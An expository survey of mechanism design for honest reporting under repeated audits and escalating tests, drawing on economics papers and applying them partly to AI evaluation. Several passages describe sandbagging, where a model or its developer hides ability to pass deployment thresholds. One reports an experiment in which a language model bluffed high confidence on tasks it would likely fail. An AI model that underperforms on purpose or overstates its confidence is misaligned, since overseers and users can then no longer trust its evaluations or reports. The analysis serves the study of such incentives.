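# Incentives for Honest Disclosure under Repeated Auditing with Escalating Tests

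## Reports, tests and the gain from lying

In repeated auditing with escalating tests, one party questions and tests another over many rounds, and the tests get harder. Tax authorities, firms with long-standing suppliers, examining bodies and organisations that evaluate AI systems all do something like this. The auditor sets the rules, asks for reports and runs the tests. The agent is the party being audited, and it knows something about itself that the auditor does not, which economists call its type. The problem is to find when the agent does best by telling the truth about its type, and which rules bring that about.

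Most of the tools come from mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works back to rules that would produce it. No published model seems to combine many rounds, rising difficulty, refusal and advance knowledge of the tests, so a full account has to draw on separate results for each. Real agents have several ways to avoid or distort a test. They may hold an opt-out, which is a right to refuse a test, withhold a result or leave the process. They may benefit from leakage, which occurs when they learn a test's content or date, or recognise that a task is a test. They may also resort to gaming, which improves the measured result without changing what the test is meant to measure. The analysis starts with a single round that has none of these features.

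### One round

In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020) describe such a round for a social-services agency that allocates help, such as housing, partly based on what applicants report about themselves. The agency first announces its audit policy, which is the probability that it will check each report. Applicants, who know their own circumstances and the policy, then file their reports. The agency audits some of these reports, up to a fixed budget. Applicants caught lying get nothing and pay a fine, and the rest receive whatever their reports entitle them to.

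An audit in that model reveals the truth. A test of ability may not, because the agent has to take part in it. In *Probabilistic Verification in Mechanism Design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2024), the principal (the paper's word for the auditor) hears the agent's report and chooses a test based on it. The agent sees the test and privately decides whether to try or to skip it. The principal then makes a decision after seeing only a pass or a fail, and can't tell whether an agent who failed could have passed.

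In the example used from here on, an agent knows its own ability, which is a whole number from 1 to 5. Tests have levels on the same scale, and the agent passes a level-*k* test only if its ability is at least *k* and it tries. The agent reports a number, the auditor may run a test, and the agent then receives a reward or a penalty.

Exaggeration means reporting a higher ability, or better compliance, than the true one. For example, a supplier whose true quality is 3 may report 4 because buyers pay more for a 4, but a level-4 test exposes the exaggeration.

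Suppose an AI developer has a model with ability 5, and the rules restrict deployment of anything rated 4 or above. The developer reports 3, and the model passes a level-3 test. This is concealment, which the AI literature calls sandbagging: reporting or showing less ability than one has. The incentive is plausible. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, interpret developers' published safety frameworks as public commitments that turn evaluation scores into deployment permissions, citing those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. When a lower score allows wider deployment, the developer of a more capable system benefits if it scores low.

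In the analysis by Bergemann and colleagues, the agent is the model itself, which may underperform without its developer's knowledge. They allow that an AI system's "preferences", and so its gain from lying, can be read as shorthand for coherent behaviour, which can arise without any understanding of the situation. If developers retrain or remove the models whose misconduct they detect, the remaining misconduct will tend to be the kind that escapes detection.

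The two lies need separate treatment throughout, since an agent can hide an ability that it has but cannot fake one that it lacks.

### Incentive compatibility and the revelation principle

Rules are incentive compatible if no agent gains by a false report under them. Leonid Hurwicz introduced the idea in 1972, and Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, uses a small sale to show how easily reasonable-looking rules can fail to be incentive compatible. A seller's object is worth either $0 or $80 to him, and a buyer values it at either $100 or $20. Each value is equally likely, and each trader knows only their own. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, sets the price halfway between them. A seller who puts no value on the object and says so gets $10 from the $20 buyer and $50 from the $100 buyer, or $30 on average. If he claims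 $80 instead, he makes no sale to the $20 buyer but gets $90 from the $100 buyer, so lying raises his average to $45.

In Myerson's repair, when exactly one of the two traders reports being keen to trade, the mediator moves the price in that trader's favour, to $80 or $20, but also cancels the deal one time in six. The keen seller now gains $33.33 on average whether he lies or not, so he has no reason to lie. The drawback is a one-in-twelve chance that a deal which would have benefited both sides never happens. A rule-maker usually has to give something up to get honest reports, and for an auditor much of that is the resources spent on auditing.

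The revelation principle makes it manageable to search the many possible rules for the best ones. For any outcome that a set of rules produces when every agent plays its best strategy, even if that involves lying, another set of rules produces the same outcome and makes honesty a best strategy. Suppose that under a buyer's rules every supplier does best to inflate its quality score by a tenth, and the buyer marks every score down to match. The buyer could instead inflate the reported scores itself, then mark them down as before. Suppliers would get the same outcome by reporting their true scores. Myerson argues that if an agent could still gain by lying, it could already have gained by departing from its best strategy under the original rules, which is a contradiction.

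The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on this work credits the first version of the revelation principle to Allan Gibbard in 1973. It presents rules that simply ask people to report their type as a tool for analysis, not a description of real institutions. The researcher finds the best rules that induce honest reports, then translates them into something people could use. The principle therefore lets a theorist consider only rules under which honesty is in people's interest, but it doesn't show that any existing audit has such rules.

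The revelation principle also holds when tests are added, if it is stated carefully. Ball and Kattwinkel prove a version for agents who can fail on purpose, showing that the auditor loses nothing by using only rules under which the agent reports truthfully and then tries its best. If the old rules led an agent not to try on a test, the new rules count its pass as a fail, so trying does not hurt it. Bergemann and colleagues prove a version for AI agents that act after they report. Their rules have to deter a double deviation, in which a system first understates what it can do and then disobeys its instructions.

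The proof of that second version assumes that passing is transitive, so if a 5 can pass for a 3 and a 3 can pass for a 1, then a 5 can pass for a 1. The running example satisfies this assumption, but Ball and Kattwinkel describe a case that does not. It has three types in a ring, each able to pass only as itself or as its neighbour on one side. If these types can communicate only by passing as a type, some outcomes are possible only when somebody misreports.

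The stronger assumption is commitment, the auditor's ability to bind itself in advance to rules that it may later wish to break. The mediator in the argument above learns the truth and then behaves as if it had heard only what the agent would otherwise have said, which is why Myerson calls for a "trustworthy" mediator. A buyer that learns from an honest report that its supplier is a 3 may find it hard to ignore this when it negotiates next year's contract. Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, consider a single agent and an auditor who cannot fully commit. They show that the auditor can still use rules under which telling the truth is an optimal strategy, but that the agent may not follow that strategy with probability one, so some reports may be false even under the best rules available.

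### How often the auditor must check

Research on how to economise on costly audits goes back to Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In the model, an investor puts money into a firm, and only the firm knows how well its project turned out unless someone pays to verify the outcome. A contract fixes in advance what the firm pays and when the outcome is verified.

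For the firm to report honestly, its payment must be the same whenever there is no verification. Otherwise, it would always announce whichever outcome cost it least. When there is verification, the payment plus the cost of the check must be less than that constant amount, or the firm would never ask for a check. Under the model's further assumptions, the best contract has the firm pay a fixed amount when things go well and undergo an audit only when they go badly. This is roughly a bond with a bankruptcy clause, which Townsend set out to explain.

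Townsend then proved, for a case with two possible outcomes, that the auditor doesn't need to check every bad report. A successful firm that falsely reported failure could lose everything if audited, so checking bad reports with a probability somewhat below one is enough to keep the firm honest, and it reduces the expense of auditing. He called this a major criticism of his own deterministic scheme.

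How far below one can the probability go? Let *g* be what the agent gains from an exaggeration that goes unnoticed, *p* the probability of an audit, and *F* the fine. An agent caught lying loses the gain and pays the fine as well. Measured against an honest report, the lie is worth

(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *F*

on average, and honesty pays when this is zero or less, which rearranges to

*p* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *F*).

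With a gain of 10 and a fine of 40, the auditor has to check one report in five. Lying earns the agent 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 on average if the auditor checks one report in ten, and loses it 5 if the auditor checks three in ten. A fine of 90 would lower the necessary rate to one in ten. With no fine, the auditor would have to check every report, and even then the agent would have nothing to lose by lying, only nothing to gain. The formula applies to an agent that cares only about averages and a check that always uncovers the lie. If the check uncovers the lie only half the time, the necessary rate doubles, to two in five with the fine of 40.

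Estornell and colleagues give the same condition in different notation. When *k* applicants receive a resource worth 1, the agency can run *B* audits and the fine is *c*, truth-telling is assured if (1 + *c*)(*B*/*k*) ≥ 1. With twenty places to give out and a fine worth four times a place, four audits are enough. They also prove that without audits, a fixed scoring rule keeps applicants honest only if it ignores everything they say about themselves. Working out whether any audit policy can make truthful reporting optimal is computationally intractable in general, even with two applicants.

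The auditor does not know how big a lie might be, so it has to plan for the largest one possible. In the running example, suppose that each extra level of reported ability is worth 10 to the agent and the fine stays at 40. The agent most tempted by any given claim is the one with ability 1. The figures below are calculated from the condition above, using invented payoffs.

| Reported ability | Largest gain from a false claim | Lowest audit rate that deters it |
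|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.50 |

Estornell and colleagues derive a uniform audit rate for the case in which an applicant either clears a threshold or does not. Every successful lie is then worth the same, so checking some claims less often would only make those claims more attractive to liars. With graded rewards, the same reasoning gives an audit rate that rises with the claim.

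These tests and fines address only exaggeration. A developer who reports 3 for a model of ability 5 passes the level-3 test however often the auditor runs it, and so never pays the fine. Townsend's firm was also tempted to report too little, in order to appear poor, but verification there reveals the exact outcome, whereas passing an ability test establishes only a minimum. If tests sometimes fail honest agents, a larger fine for failing can even encourage agents to claim less than the truth.

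### Harder tests and more frequent ones

An auditor can get tougher over several rounds in more than one way, and these ways are easy to confuse. Suppose a supplier is truly a 4, reports 4 and passes a level-4 test in its first year.

Under scheduled escalation, test difficulty rises on a timetable fixed in advance. The buyer has announced that every supplier will face level 4 in the first year and level 5 in the second, regardless of what any supplier reports or scores. Under responsive escalation, the next test is harder because of what the agent reported or scored. The supplier faces level 5 next year because it showed itself to be a 4. If it had passed itself off as a 3, it would have faced level 4. The supplier therefore has a reason, absent under scheduled escalation, to hide its ability now so that it avoids harder demands later. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

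Auditing more often after suspicion is different from escalating the test. When the buyer notices an oddity in the paperwork, it raises the chance of a test from 0.2 to 0.6 but keeps the test at level 4. Estornell and colleagues study a policy of this kind. The agency always checks a report that cannot be true, never checks one that cannot be false, and spreads the remaining audits evenly over the suspicious ones. It decides whom to check but uses the same check for everyone.

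In the condition, suspicion raises *p* and escalation raises *k*. A higher *p* makes exaggeration less attractive and does little more than inconvenience an honest agent. A higher *k* changes what a failure means. If the supplier that reported 4 fails at level 4, it either overstated its quality or did not try. An honest supplier of quality 4 would also fail at level 5, so a fine for that failure would punish it for telling the truth. The stakes also grow with the number of rounds left, because the agent can lose its continuation value, meaning what it expects to gain from all later rounds. The threat of that loss works much like a larger fine.

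## Exaggeration: how random audits and later rounds deter it

An auditor responsible for many agents rarely has the staff to check claims as often as the one-round condition requires. It has to choose which reports to check, and it may have to tolerate some inaccuracy to check fewer. If the same agents return each round, it can check less. How much less depends on how long the relationship will last and what the auditor can observe.

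### Spreading a limited number of audits

Suppose a teacher sets a home exam, asks students to report their own scores, and has time to retest only a few of them in class. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) look for the best rule that meets two requirements. Telling the truth must be a best choice for each student whatever the others report, and a truthful student must never get a grade below her true score. The second requirement must hold even if other students lie, because some people misreport by mistake or don't see why honesty benefits them.

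Their rule has a cutoff. Students who report a score at or below the cutoff get the cutoff as their grade, and the teacher never retests them. Those who report more get the grade they claim, unless a retest exposes a lie, in which case they get the lowest grade that the rules allow. For a reported score *r*, a cutoff *c* and a lowest possible grade of −*x*, the teacher retests with probability

(*r* − *c*) / (*r* + *x*).

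This is the one-round condition in another form. Anyone can get a grade of *c* just by asking for it. Compared with that, a successful lie gains *r* − *c* and a failed lie loses *c* + *x*. Every lie above the cutoff then earns an average grade of exactly *c*, so no lie does better than the truth.

In the running example, the reward equals the ability level, and a caught liar gets no reward and pays no fine. The figures below come from applying the formula to a population with equal numbers at each ability level from 1 to 5.

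| Cutoff | Audit rate for a report of 2 | of 3 | of 4 | of 5 | Share of agents audited | Average overpayment, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.2 |

A higher cutoff saves audits by overpaying the weakest agents. Meir and colleagues prove that no rule that meets their requirements can avoid this trade-off, whatever the distribution of abilities. Under any such rule, every honest agent must get at least the most that a liar could expect, which fixes the least possible overpayment. Holding liars down to that amount takes at least as many audits as the cutoff rule uses.

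The rule can require far fewer audits when few people are near the bottom of the scale. Meir and colleagues calculate that, for US incomes in 2013, auditing 30% of taxpayers would give everyone the right tax rate under a rule that taxes the whole income of anyone caught lying. Capping the top rate at 25% would cut the share audited to 14.6% but introduce a small average error. For scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, retesting 20% of students would keep the average error below 5% of the grade. These figures are calculated from published distributions, and nobody has tried the rule on real taxpayers or students.

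An auditor willing to shortchange honest agents has another way to reduce the number of audits it needs. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) considers a regulator that hands out carbon permits and can audit only a fixed number of firms. The best rule also has a cutoff, below which a firm gets a basic allowance without an audit. Firms that ask for more enter a random draw for audits. A firm that passes its audit gets the full amount it asked for, while a firm that isn't drawn gets less, even if it was honest. Honest firms therefore prefer to be audited. Giving undrawn firms less than they asked for makes an undetected lie less valuable, so fewer audits are enough to deter lying, but it violates Meir and colleagues' second demand.

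Both rules make all available lies equally unattractive, as the uniform audits of Estornell and colleagues do, so the auditor wastes no checks on a lie that is already less tempting than the rest.

Both rules also assume that a check reveals the truth. A student can have a bad day, and a teacher who punishes every shortfall will then punish some honest students. For noisy checks, Meir and colleagues replace the punishment with a grading formula. In the simplest version, scores run from 0 to 1 and the teacher retests a student who reports *r* with probability *r*. Without a retest the grade is *r* + 1/4. With one it is 2*s* − 3/4, where *s* is the score in class. A student whose true average score is *t* can then expect a grade of

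1/4 + *t*² − (*r* − *t*)²,

which is highest when she reports *r* = *t*. She can't gain by failing the retest on purpose, since her grade rises with her score. With scores spread evenly, the teacher has to retest half the class, grades come out one-twelfth too high on average, and an unlucky honest student can end up with a negative grade. Honesty still pays on average, but the promise never to punish a truthful student now holds only on average too.

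### When agents settle on the worst equilibrium

In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Rules that make honesty an equilibrium may also allow equilibria in which many agents lie. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, assume that agents will settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the auditor, and ask what the auditor should do in that case.

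One of their examples has equal numbers of low and high types. An honest low type receives 1 and an honest high type receives 2. A low type that claims to be high also receives 2, but pays a penalty of 4 if the auditor checks. If the auditor checks with probability *p*, lying is worth 2 − 4*p* on average, so a low type breaks even at an audit rate of one in four. Every low type lies if the rate is lower, and everyone is honest if it is higher. Low types are indifferent at exactly one in four, and any mixture of honesty and lying is an equilibrium. After subtracting the cost of audits, the auditor gets 1/4 in the worst of these equilibria and almost 15/8 if it checks very slightly more often.

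This example has no best audit rate. Any rate above one in four works, so the auditor could always do slightly fewer audits, but at exactly one in four honesty is no longer guaranteed. Das and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes as close to the ideal as the auditor likes. The one-round condition permits an audit rate exactly at the break-even point, but an auditor that can't count on indifferent agents to be honest should stay slightly above it.

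Since the penalty in this model depends only on the claim, a given lie is worth the same to every agent who tells it. Agents tell the truth if their honest payment exceeds the value of the best lie, and the rest all make the most profitable false claims. When audits are expensive, the auditor may do best to leave some agents lying. In simulations with three types, paying all agents the top rate cost the auditor less than enforcing honesty when nearly all of them belonged to the highest type.

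A fixed audit budget creates a further danger, because each liar is less likely to be audited when more agents lie. Suppose each level of ability is worth 10, and an agent caught falsely claiming a 5 forfeits the reward of 50 and pays a fine of 40. Under the threshold derived by Das and colleagues, an auditor that can check at most one agent in nine can't rule out an equilibrium in which everyone claims a 5. If everyone does so, a liar expects at least 50 − 90/9 = 40, which is as much as an honest 4 receives and more than any weaker agent would receive for honesty.

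With a larger budget, the auditor can break up such an equilibrium by basing its audits on the whole pattern of reports. If more agents claim the top level than the population contains, the auditor spends its entire budget on auditing top claims. To do this, it needs to know well how abilities are distributed. When the auditor pays for each audit instead of drawing on a fixed budget, reacting to the pattern of reports works no better than well-chosen fixed audit rates, provided that penalties do not rise proportionally faster than payments.

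### What a caught liar loses later

*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) compares a firm's expected payoffs from complying and from violating when the firm faces the auditor repeatedly and a detected violation ends the relationship. If no audit takes place, an honest firm and a dishonest one enter the next round with the same record, so their expected future payoffs are equal and cancel out of the comparison. Future payoffs therefore affect the firm's choice only through the chance that an audit finds the violation.

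Let *V* be the value of being in good standing at the start of the next round, and let the discount factor *δ* be what a payment next round is worth relative to the same payment now. A caught liar loses *δV* on top of the gain *g* and the fine *F*, so honesty pays when

*p* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *F* + *δV*).

Suppose exaggerating gains 10, there is no fine, the discount factor is 0.9, and an honest standing is worth 2 a round forever. Good standing next round is then worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, or 18 today. The auditor needs to check at least 10/28 of reports, or about 36%, instead of the 100% it would have to check if there were no later rounds.

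The condition that deters a single lie also deters repeated lying. Suppose an agent exaggerates every round until the auditor catches it, receives its ordinary payoff of 2 in that round, and gets nothing afterwards. If the auditor checks 30% of reports, the agent can expect a total of about 24.3, compared with 20 if it is always honest. If the auditor checks 40%, the expected total falls to 17.4. The audit rate needed to deter exaggeration is lower for more patient agents, falling from 83% with a discount factor of 0.5 to 5% with a discount factor of 0.99.

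Permanent exclusion is a drastic penalty, and many auditors use probation instead. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) models a provider that drops to the first tier of probation when it fails a check, climbs one tier after each clean round, and eventually regains good standing. Suppose probation lasts three rounds and pays nothing, while good standing pays 2 per round. By the same arithmetic as before, being put on probation costs the agent only 4.9, so the auditor has to check 67% of reports. An agent in its first round of probation has less to lose, because another failure only sends it back to the start. That costs it about 1.5, so the auditor has to check 87% of its reports to deter it. False alarms weaken the threat further, because an honest agent values good standing less if it expects to be put on probation by mistake.

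A known last round removes the threat. The next table keeps the gain of 10, the discount factor of 0.9 and the 2 a round. It assumes that there is no fine, that anyone caught is excluded, and that the auditor keeps the agent honest in all later rounds.

| Rounds left after this one | Future value lost if caught | Lowest audit rate that deters |
|---|---|---|
| No end | 18.0 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 15.8 | 0.39 |
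| 10 | 11.7 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

If the auditor instead holds its rate at 40% until the end, the agent is honest at first and then exaggerates in each of the last six rounds. This doesn't happen if the agent never knows which round is the last. When every round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the agent weighs the future just as it would with a discount factor of 0.9.

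Audits need not become more frequent as the end approaches, however. In Li and Libgober (2026), *The Dynamics of Verification when Searching for Quality*, a chief executive looking for a company to buy wants any deal, while the board wants only a good one. The board can investigate a target at a cost but can't pay the executive to be honest. If it catches a lie, it approves nothing from then on. When the horizon is long and checks are cheap, the board does best to set a deadline at which it will approve any target, good or bad.

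An executive with a poor target can admit it and try again, or call it good and risk getting nothing if the board checks. If a deal is worth 1 and the board checks with probability *p*, lying is worth 1 − *p*. Honesty is worth *δV*, where *δ* is the discount factor and *V* is the expected value of trying again in the next round. To deter lying, the board must therefore check with a probability of at least 1 − *δV*. As the deadline approaches, an honest executive becomes more certain of a deal, so *V* rises and the required probability falls. With a discount factor of 0.9, it falls to 10% in the round before the deadline.

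The pattern can reverse when time is short and a poor acquisition is worse than none. The board would then refuse a poor target even in the last round, so an honest executive who has found nothing good gets nothing. Because the executive has no future prospects to lose at that point, the board should check the last claim with certainty if their interests conflict enough. In both cases, the need for checking depends on the value of an honest executive's remaining prospects, which may rise or fall as the end approaches.

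### Checking past offenders more often

Agents on probation need more checking because they have less to lose. An auditor can also reward or punish agents by changing how often it checks them. Joseph Greenberg proposed such a scheme for tax authorities in *Avoiding Tax Avoidance* (1984), and Winston Harrington developed a related one for pollution inspections in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988). Harrington wanted to explain why many firms seemed to obey environmental rules although inspections were rare and fines were small.

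An example with invented payoffs shows how such a scheme works. An undetected exaggeration is worth 10, the law caps the fine at 20, and the auditor can check one report in four, which is fewer than the one in three needed to meet the one-round condition. If every report is equally likely to be checked, exaggerating gains 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5 on average, so everyone exaggerates.

The auditor now divides the agents into a lenient group and a strict group, and still checks a quarter of the reports in each. A liar caught in the lenient group forfeits the gain but pays no fine, and moves to the strict group. A liar caught in the strict group pays the full fine of 20 and stays there. An agent that passes a check in the strict group returns to the lenient one.

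With a discount factor of 0.9, being in the lenient group is worth 13.6 more than being in the strict one, because its members can lie at little risk. Honesty gives an agent in the strict group a one-in-four chance of returning to the lenient group. That chance is worth about 3.1, more than the 2.5 the agent would gain by lying. Agents therefore lie in the lenient group and tell the truth in the strict one. In the long run, half the agents are in each group, so half the reports are honest, whereas the same number of audits produced no honest reports before.

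The auditor does this by forgiving first offences. If it also charged the fine of 20 in the lenient group, that group would be worth only 4.5 more than the strict one, and the prospect of returning to it would no longer keep anyone honest.

Greenberg's scheme has a third group for agents caught cheating in the second. The auditor checks its members every round, permanently, so they can never gain by lying. Adding this group to the example lets the auditor lower its rate in the strict group to 16%, because agents there now risk losing all future gains from lying. They also stay in the strict group longer, because they must pass a check to leave and checks are less frequent. About 61% of reports are then honest, the auditor checks fewer than one in five overall, and the third group stays empty. With more patient agents, the auditor can lower the strict group's rate further, and the lenient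 group shrinks. This is how Greenberg could show that even a small audit budget can keep evasion close to zero.

These figures hold only if the checks never make mistakes. If a check sometimes fails an honest agent, some honest agents will end up in the third group and be unable to leave.

### Counting reports over many rounds

A long record also lets the auditor test claims without inspecting any of them. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007), Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein considered an agent who faces many similar decisions and whose type varies independently across them. If the auditor knows how often each type should occur, it can give the agent a quota for each report.

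Suppose a supplier delivers twenty batches, each equally likely to be a 3 or a 4, and the buyer accepts exactly ten claims of 4, so the supplier can no longer call every batch a 4. The quota can also harm an honest supplier, because one who happens to have twelve 4s must call two of them 3s. These chance differences shrink as a share of the total as the number of batches grows. The typical deviation from the expected number of 4s is about two in twenty batches, but only about twenty-two in two thousand.

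Counting how often a supplier uses each label cannot detect swapped labels. A supplier that labels its ten worst batches 4 and its ten best batches 3 still reports the correct number of each. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (Doval and Smolin, 2026) formalizes the distinction between detectable and undetectable lies for a very patient agent. A designer who can use the history of reports can punish any strategy whose frequencies differ from the true ones, but the rules must make the undetectable lies unprofitable by other means.

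Whether a supplier gains by swapping labels depends on which batches benefit most from a high label. If calling a batch a 4 brings the supplier an extra 10 whatever its quality, swapping labels doesn't change the supplier's total. If the label brings 12 for a bad batch and 10 for a good one, each swap gains the supplier 2 and leaves the count of each label the same. Quotas work when no rearrangement of the reports would raise the agent's total, a condition economists call cyclical monotonicity. Doval and Smolin find that when the parties can pay each other freely, monitoring how often each label is used does not widen the range of allocations the designer can achieve, because payments can already do everything the counts would.

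Counting an agent's claims over time doesn't help if its type never changes. A supplier that only makes 3s can call every batch a 4, and a buyer who knows only that half of all suppliers are 4s has no expected frequency to compare that supplier's claims with. The buyer can instead count claims across suppliers. Meir and colleagues describe a version in which the auditor knows exactly how many agents there are of each type. The auditor finds the highest type claimed by more agents than actually have it, and checks everyone who claimed it. In the only equilibrium, all agents tell the truth and the auditor checks nobody. Meir and colleagues call this a "toy mechanism" because an auditor will hardly ever know these numbers exactly.

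### Adaptive audits without fines or prior knowledge

Charities and public bodies often can't fine anyone, and may not know how often an honest agent would make a high claim. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, study a planner in this position. In each round, several agents report how much an indivisible resource, such as time on a shared computer, is worth to them, and the planner gives it to one of them. The planner can audit the winner afterwards, but it can't take the resource back or charge for it. It can punish a liar only by treating them worse in later rounds.

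If the planner audits every winner with the same fixed probability, it can reduce misallocation only by running proportionally more audits. Under Dai and colleagues' adaptive rule, the total loss compared with always serving the agent who values the resource most stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds there are, and the expected number of audits grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Both the limit and the expected number of audits rise steeply with the number of agents.

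The repeated-round condition suggests why so few audits can be enough. The winner keeps the resource even if caught lying, and loses only the value of future rounds. To deter a lie, the audit probability *p* times that future value must be at least the gain *g* from lying. If the gain is 10 and each remaining round is worth 2, without discounting, the necessary audit rate with *n* rounds to go is 5/*n*. These rates add up to about 15 audits over 100 rounds, 27 over 1,000 and 39 over 10,000. In the last few rounds, even a certain audit doesn't deter a lie. This is a simplified calculation. The proof by Dai and colleagues also has to handle a planner that starts out ignorant.

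The main difficulty is that the planner doesn't know how often an agent would win if everyone were honest. It must estimate this to threaten the agent with the loss of future wins, and its only data are reports from agents who may want to distort the estimate. Dai and colleagues let agents flag an estimate as biased and prove that doing so is in the agents' interest. The researchers can't rely on the revelation principle, because no single set of rules makes honesty optimal under every distribution the planner might face.

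Das and colleagues also model an auditor that learns over many rounds without knowing the distribution. Their agents respond only to the current round's audit rates, so the auditor gets better at choosing those rates but can't deter exaggeration by threatening consequences in later rounds.

### When the auditor sees only results

In the models so far, the auditor can check a claim against the truth or has committed to a rule that rewards accurate claims. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study a two-round game with neither and find that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round.

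A user can do a task herself, reliably but with effort, or pay a smaller fee to an AI agent that may fail. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. It earns the fee whenever the user delegates, even if it fails. The user is unsure how able the agent is and whether it is an honest type that always reports truthfully or a strategic type that maximises its fees. She sees the outcome only if she delegates.

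In the last round, a strategic agent cares only about the fee. If the user took confidence reports at face value, the agent would claim high confidence on every task, so honest reporting can't be an equilibrium. Honest reporting also fails in the first round, which is more surprising because the agent still has a reputation to protect. If the user believes that every agent is reporting honestly, she expects a task with a high-confidence report to be easy and attributes any failure to bad luck. A strategic agent can therefore bluff on a hard task, fail, and lose none of its reputation for honesty.

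A failure makes the user suspicious enough to withhold future work only if the agent sometimes bluffs. Arghal and colleagues calculate how often it bluffs when the user delegates only after a high report. If her trust is strong enough to survive a failure, the agent bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would destroy her trust, the agent weighs a guaranteed fee now against the risk of losing the next one. When hard tasks fail 85% of the time, it bluffs on all of them if it gives the current fee more than 0.85 times the weight of the next. A more patient agent bluffs on only some of them, just often enough that a single failure leaves the user undecided about trusting it again.

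This result depends on several assumptions. The user can't inspect the agent's private estimate, and an agent who honestly reports a high estimate can still fail once. Noise alone would not rule out honesty, since Meir and colleagues' grading formula makes honesty optimal in a single round with noisy checks. But their teacher commits to the formula in advance. The user in *The Confidence Game* pays the same fee for success and failure, imposes no fines, and does what is best for her in each round given her beliefs, so she can't commit to punishing a failure that she regards as bad luck.

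The fixed ending also matters, although Arghal and colleagues argue that the second round can represent all later rounds of a longer game. Their proof for the first round, unlike the one for the last, relies on ruling out second-round equilibria that would leave both sides worse off than another equilibrium would. The result therefore doesn't contradict the repeated-round condition, which assumes an auditor that can verify the report and will carry out its threat.

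Arghal and colleagues also put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success, so that any misreporting would come from the incentives and not from poor self-knowledge. Across 100 combinations of beliefs and patience, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, and almost never understated its confidence on the others. It bluffed less than the theory predicts, and may have done so because it underestimated how often a bluff would work. When asked about its payoffs, it put the chance that the user would delegate after a high report at 68% on average, when she was certain to.

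On real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.096 when the researchers asked it directly and by 0.192 inside the game. Its reports also became less informative, with the gap in confidence between correct and incorrect answers falling from 0.285 to 0.139. The user in these experiments was a mathematical rule for updating beliefs perfectly, so the results show how the model responds to the incentives, not how people would react to the model.

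Arghal and colleagues combined the measured behaviour with their model of the user to estimate how much the bluffing harms her. A user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew how the agent misreports and adjusted for it would recover only 29% of that loss. She could not recover the rest because the agent gives the same report for easy and hard tasks, so she cannot tell them apart.

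The same game can also reward an agent for understating its confidence. A rejected agent produces no result, so a low report protects it from a failure that might damage its reputation. An agent benefits from understating its confidence on an easy task only if the user treats a low report at least as favourably as a high one, which she does only if she thinks fewer than half of all agents are honest. In every equilibrium where the agent understates its confidence on easy tasks, it also overstates its confidence on some hard ones.

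## Concealment: why a test can prove ability but not its absence

A level-4 test exposes a false claim of ability 4. If the auditor suspects an agent of hiding ability 4, the same test may be inconclusive, because the agent can fail on purpose. Passing a test shows that the agent has at least that level of ability, but failing shows that it lacks that ability only if it tried.

An auditor learns less from a failed test the more often able agents fail on purpose. Suppose abilities 1 to 5 are equally common, so 40% of agents could pass a level-4 test. If everyone tries, an agent that fails must have an ability below 4. If half of the able agents fail on purpose, a quarter of the agents that fail could have passed. If all the able agents fail on purpose, nobody passes, and the auditor knows no more than before the test.

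### Who can pass for whom

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont gave this problem its standard form in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986). In their model, each type has a list of the types it can pass for, and the auditor only has to guard against lies on that list. In the running example, an agent of ability 3 can pass for a 1, a 2 or a 3. Each of the five types could falsely claim to be any of the other four, which makes twenty possible false claims. Testing every claim at its own level rules out the ten exaggerations, but the ten understatements remain possible.

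Those ten always succeed, so only the rewards can deter them. If all agents value the rewards alike, honesty is a best strategy only when the reward never falls as demonstrated ability rises. Suppose a regulator allows developers to deploy systems of ability 1, 2 and 3, which is worth 10, 20 and 30 to them respectively, but forbids deployment of a 4 or a 5. A developer with a 5 gains 30 by having it pass as a 3. The regulator could restore honesty by allowing the 4s and 5s some restricted use worth at least 30. If it insists on giving their developers nothing, it can keep developers honest only by giving nothing to anyone.

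Real tests sometimes give wrong results, so Ball and Kattwinkel's version gives each type a probability of passing each test. A penalty for failing deters a false claim only if the liar would fail more often than an honest agent who makes the same claim. Exaggerators usually would, but an agent that conceals its ability would not, because a 5 that takes a level-3 test passes at least as often as a real 3. If real 3s pass 80% of the time and 5s pass 99%, a fine of 40 for failing costs an honest 3 an average of 8 and a 5 posing as a 3 only 0.4.

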